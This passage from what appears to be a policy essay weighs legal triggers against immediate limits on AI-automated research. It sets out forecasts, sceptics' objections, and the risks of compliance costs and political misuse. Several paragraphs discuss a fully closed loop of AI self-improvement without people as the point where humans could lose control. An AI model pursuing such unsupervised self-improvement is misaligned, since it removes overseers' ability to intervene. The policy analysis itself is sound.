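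If forecasts like these are right, a country that starts legislating for triggers now could finish after the danger has arrived. Waiting for a trigger also makes restraint harder, because by then the developer has something extremely valuable, its investors are counting on it, and its rivals are close behind. A government that promises to act at a certain level also implies that it won't act sooner, and companies will point this out.

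Other forecasts leave more time. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. All of these forecasts extend recent trends, and the people who make them were recently surprised by how fast progress was, so the predicted dates could be too early or too late.

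Immediate limits would also need much of the same defining and checking as triggers. Somebody would have to define what the limit forbids, which is difficult because, as one of Field and colleagues' participants observed, even a compiler, the software that translates code for a computer, can improve a program automatically. Inspectors would have to check that companies comply. Brakel's limit would last until research had made self-improvement safe, so somebody would also have to certify that it had. The main difference is that immediate limits require developers to show that automated research is safe before they continue it, whereas triggers require the government to show that the research has become dangerous before stopping it.

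If Christiano's forecast is right, the burden should fall on developers, and a trigger system that takes a year to build would be a poor substitute for a pause. If onset is some years away, or may never come, that burden would be very expensive. Supporters of triggers can narrow the disagreement by setting the first triggers low. The pace has plausibly doubled already, so by their own argument resident examiners should be at work now. Critics would be right to suspect a government that adopted triggers and then did nothing until the next milestone.

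### The case that triggers are premature

Sceptics think people have misread the acceleration itself. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that people confuse delegating a task to AI with automating it, and automating tasks with automating the whole process. He says none of these guarantees faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Companies ship software only moderately faster and still need engineers, although a year ago people expected AI-written code to cause an explosion of new software and make engineers obsolete.

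Narayanan expects research to go the same way, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work between the tasks, which is hard to define but essential. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will have similar ideas, so the field could learn less even if each researcher produces more.

Salvaggio suggests that the measurements might mislead because benchmarks consist largely of problems whose answers a computer can check, and much recent progress comes from training models on the same kind of problem. In a study this summer, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed badly at the research itself, for example by continuing with approaches that had plainly stopped working. Narayanan, whose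 work has found similar limits, concedes that developers might overcome them soon.

This strengthens the case against triggers based on the share of tasks or code that AI handles, but it is a weaker objection to measuring the pace of progress. METR estimated progress rather than delegation, although much of its evidence came from well-defined tasks, where Salvaggio's objection applies. If the sceptics are right, companies will rarely reach the higher milestones, and the main burden of the system will be reports, examiners and an occasional false alarm.

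Narayanan considers a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds, because that is where people could lose control. He quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. A closed loop could be clearly prohibited, but it would be a late warning sign because the danger would already have begun. A government that accepted his view would still want to know each year how many points remained at which a person could step in.

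### Entrenchment and misuse

Another objection is that triggers would protect the companies they were supposed to restrain. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $100 million. Large developers would also help write the milestones, since they have most of the data, and they could choose ones that suited their own methods. A notice might even advertise a company to customers and investors as having the most powerful technology.

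Exempting small companies would reduce the burden but create the blind spot described earlier, and a company that outgrew the exemption could face every duty at once. Duties that increase in steps would reduce both problems. A small developer might file one page a year on its research compute and host examiners only if that figure became large. Fees proportional to revenue could pay for the examiners, so a newcomer would not have to hire an expensive auditor.

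Political misuse is harder to prevent. A hostile official could demand repeated examinations of a company that had criticised the government, or find that one developer had crossed a threshold while overlooking the same crossing at its rival. Published tests that apply to every developer would expose such favouritism, and courts could then act on it. The tests would not stop a government willing to ignore its own rules, but officials can already restrict a single company without a trigger system, as the June order against Anthropic showed.
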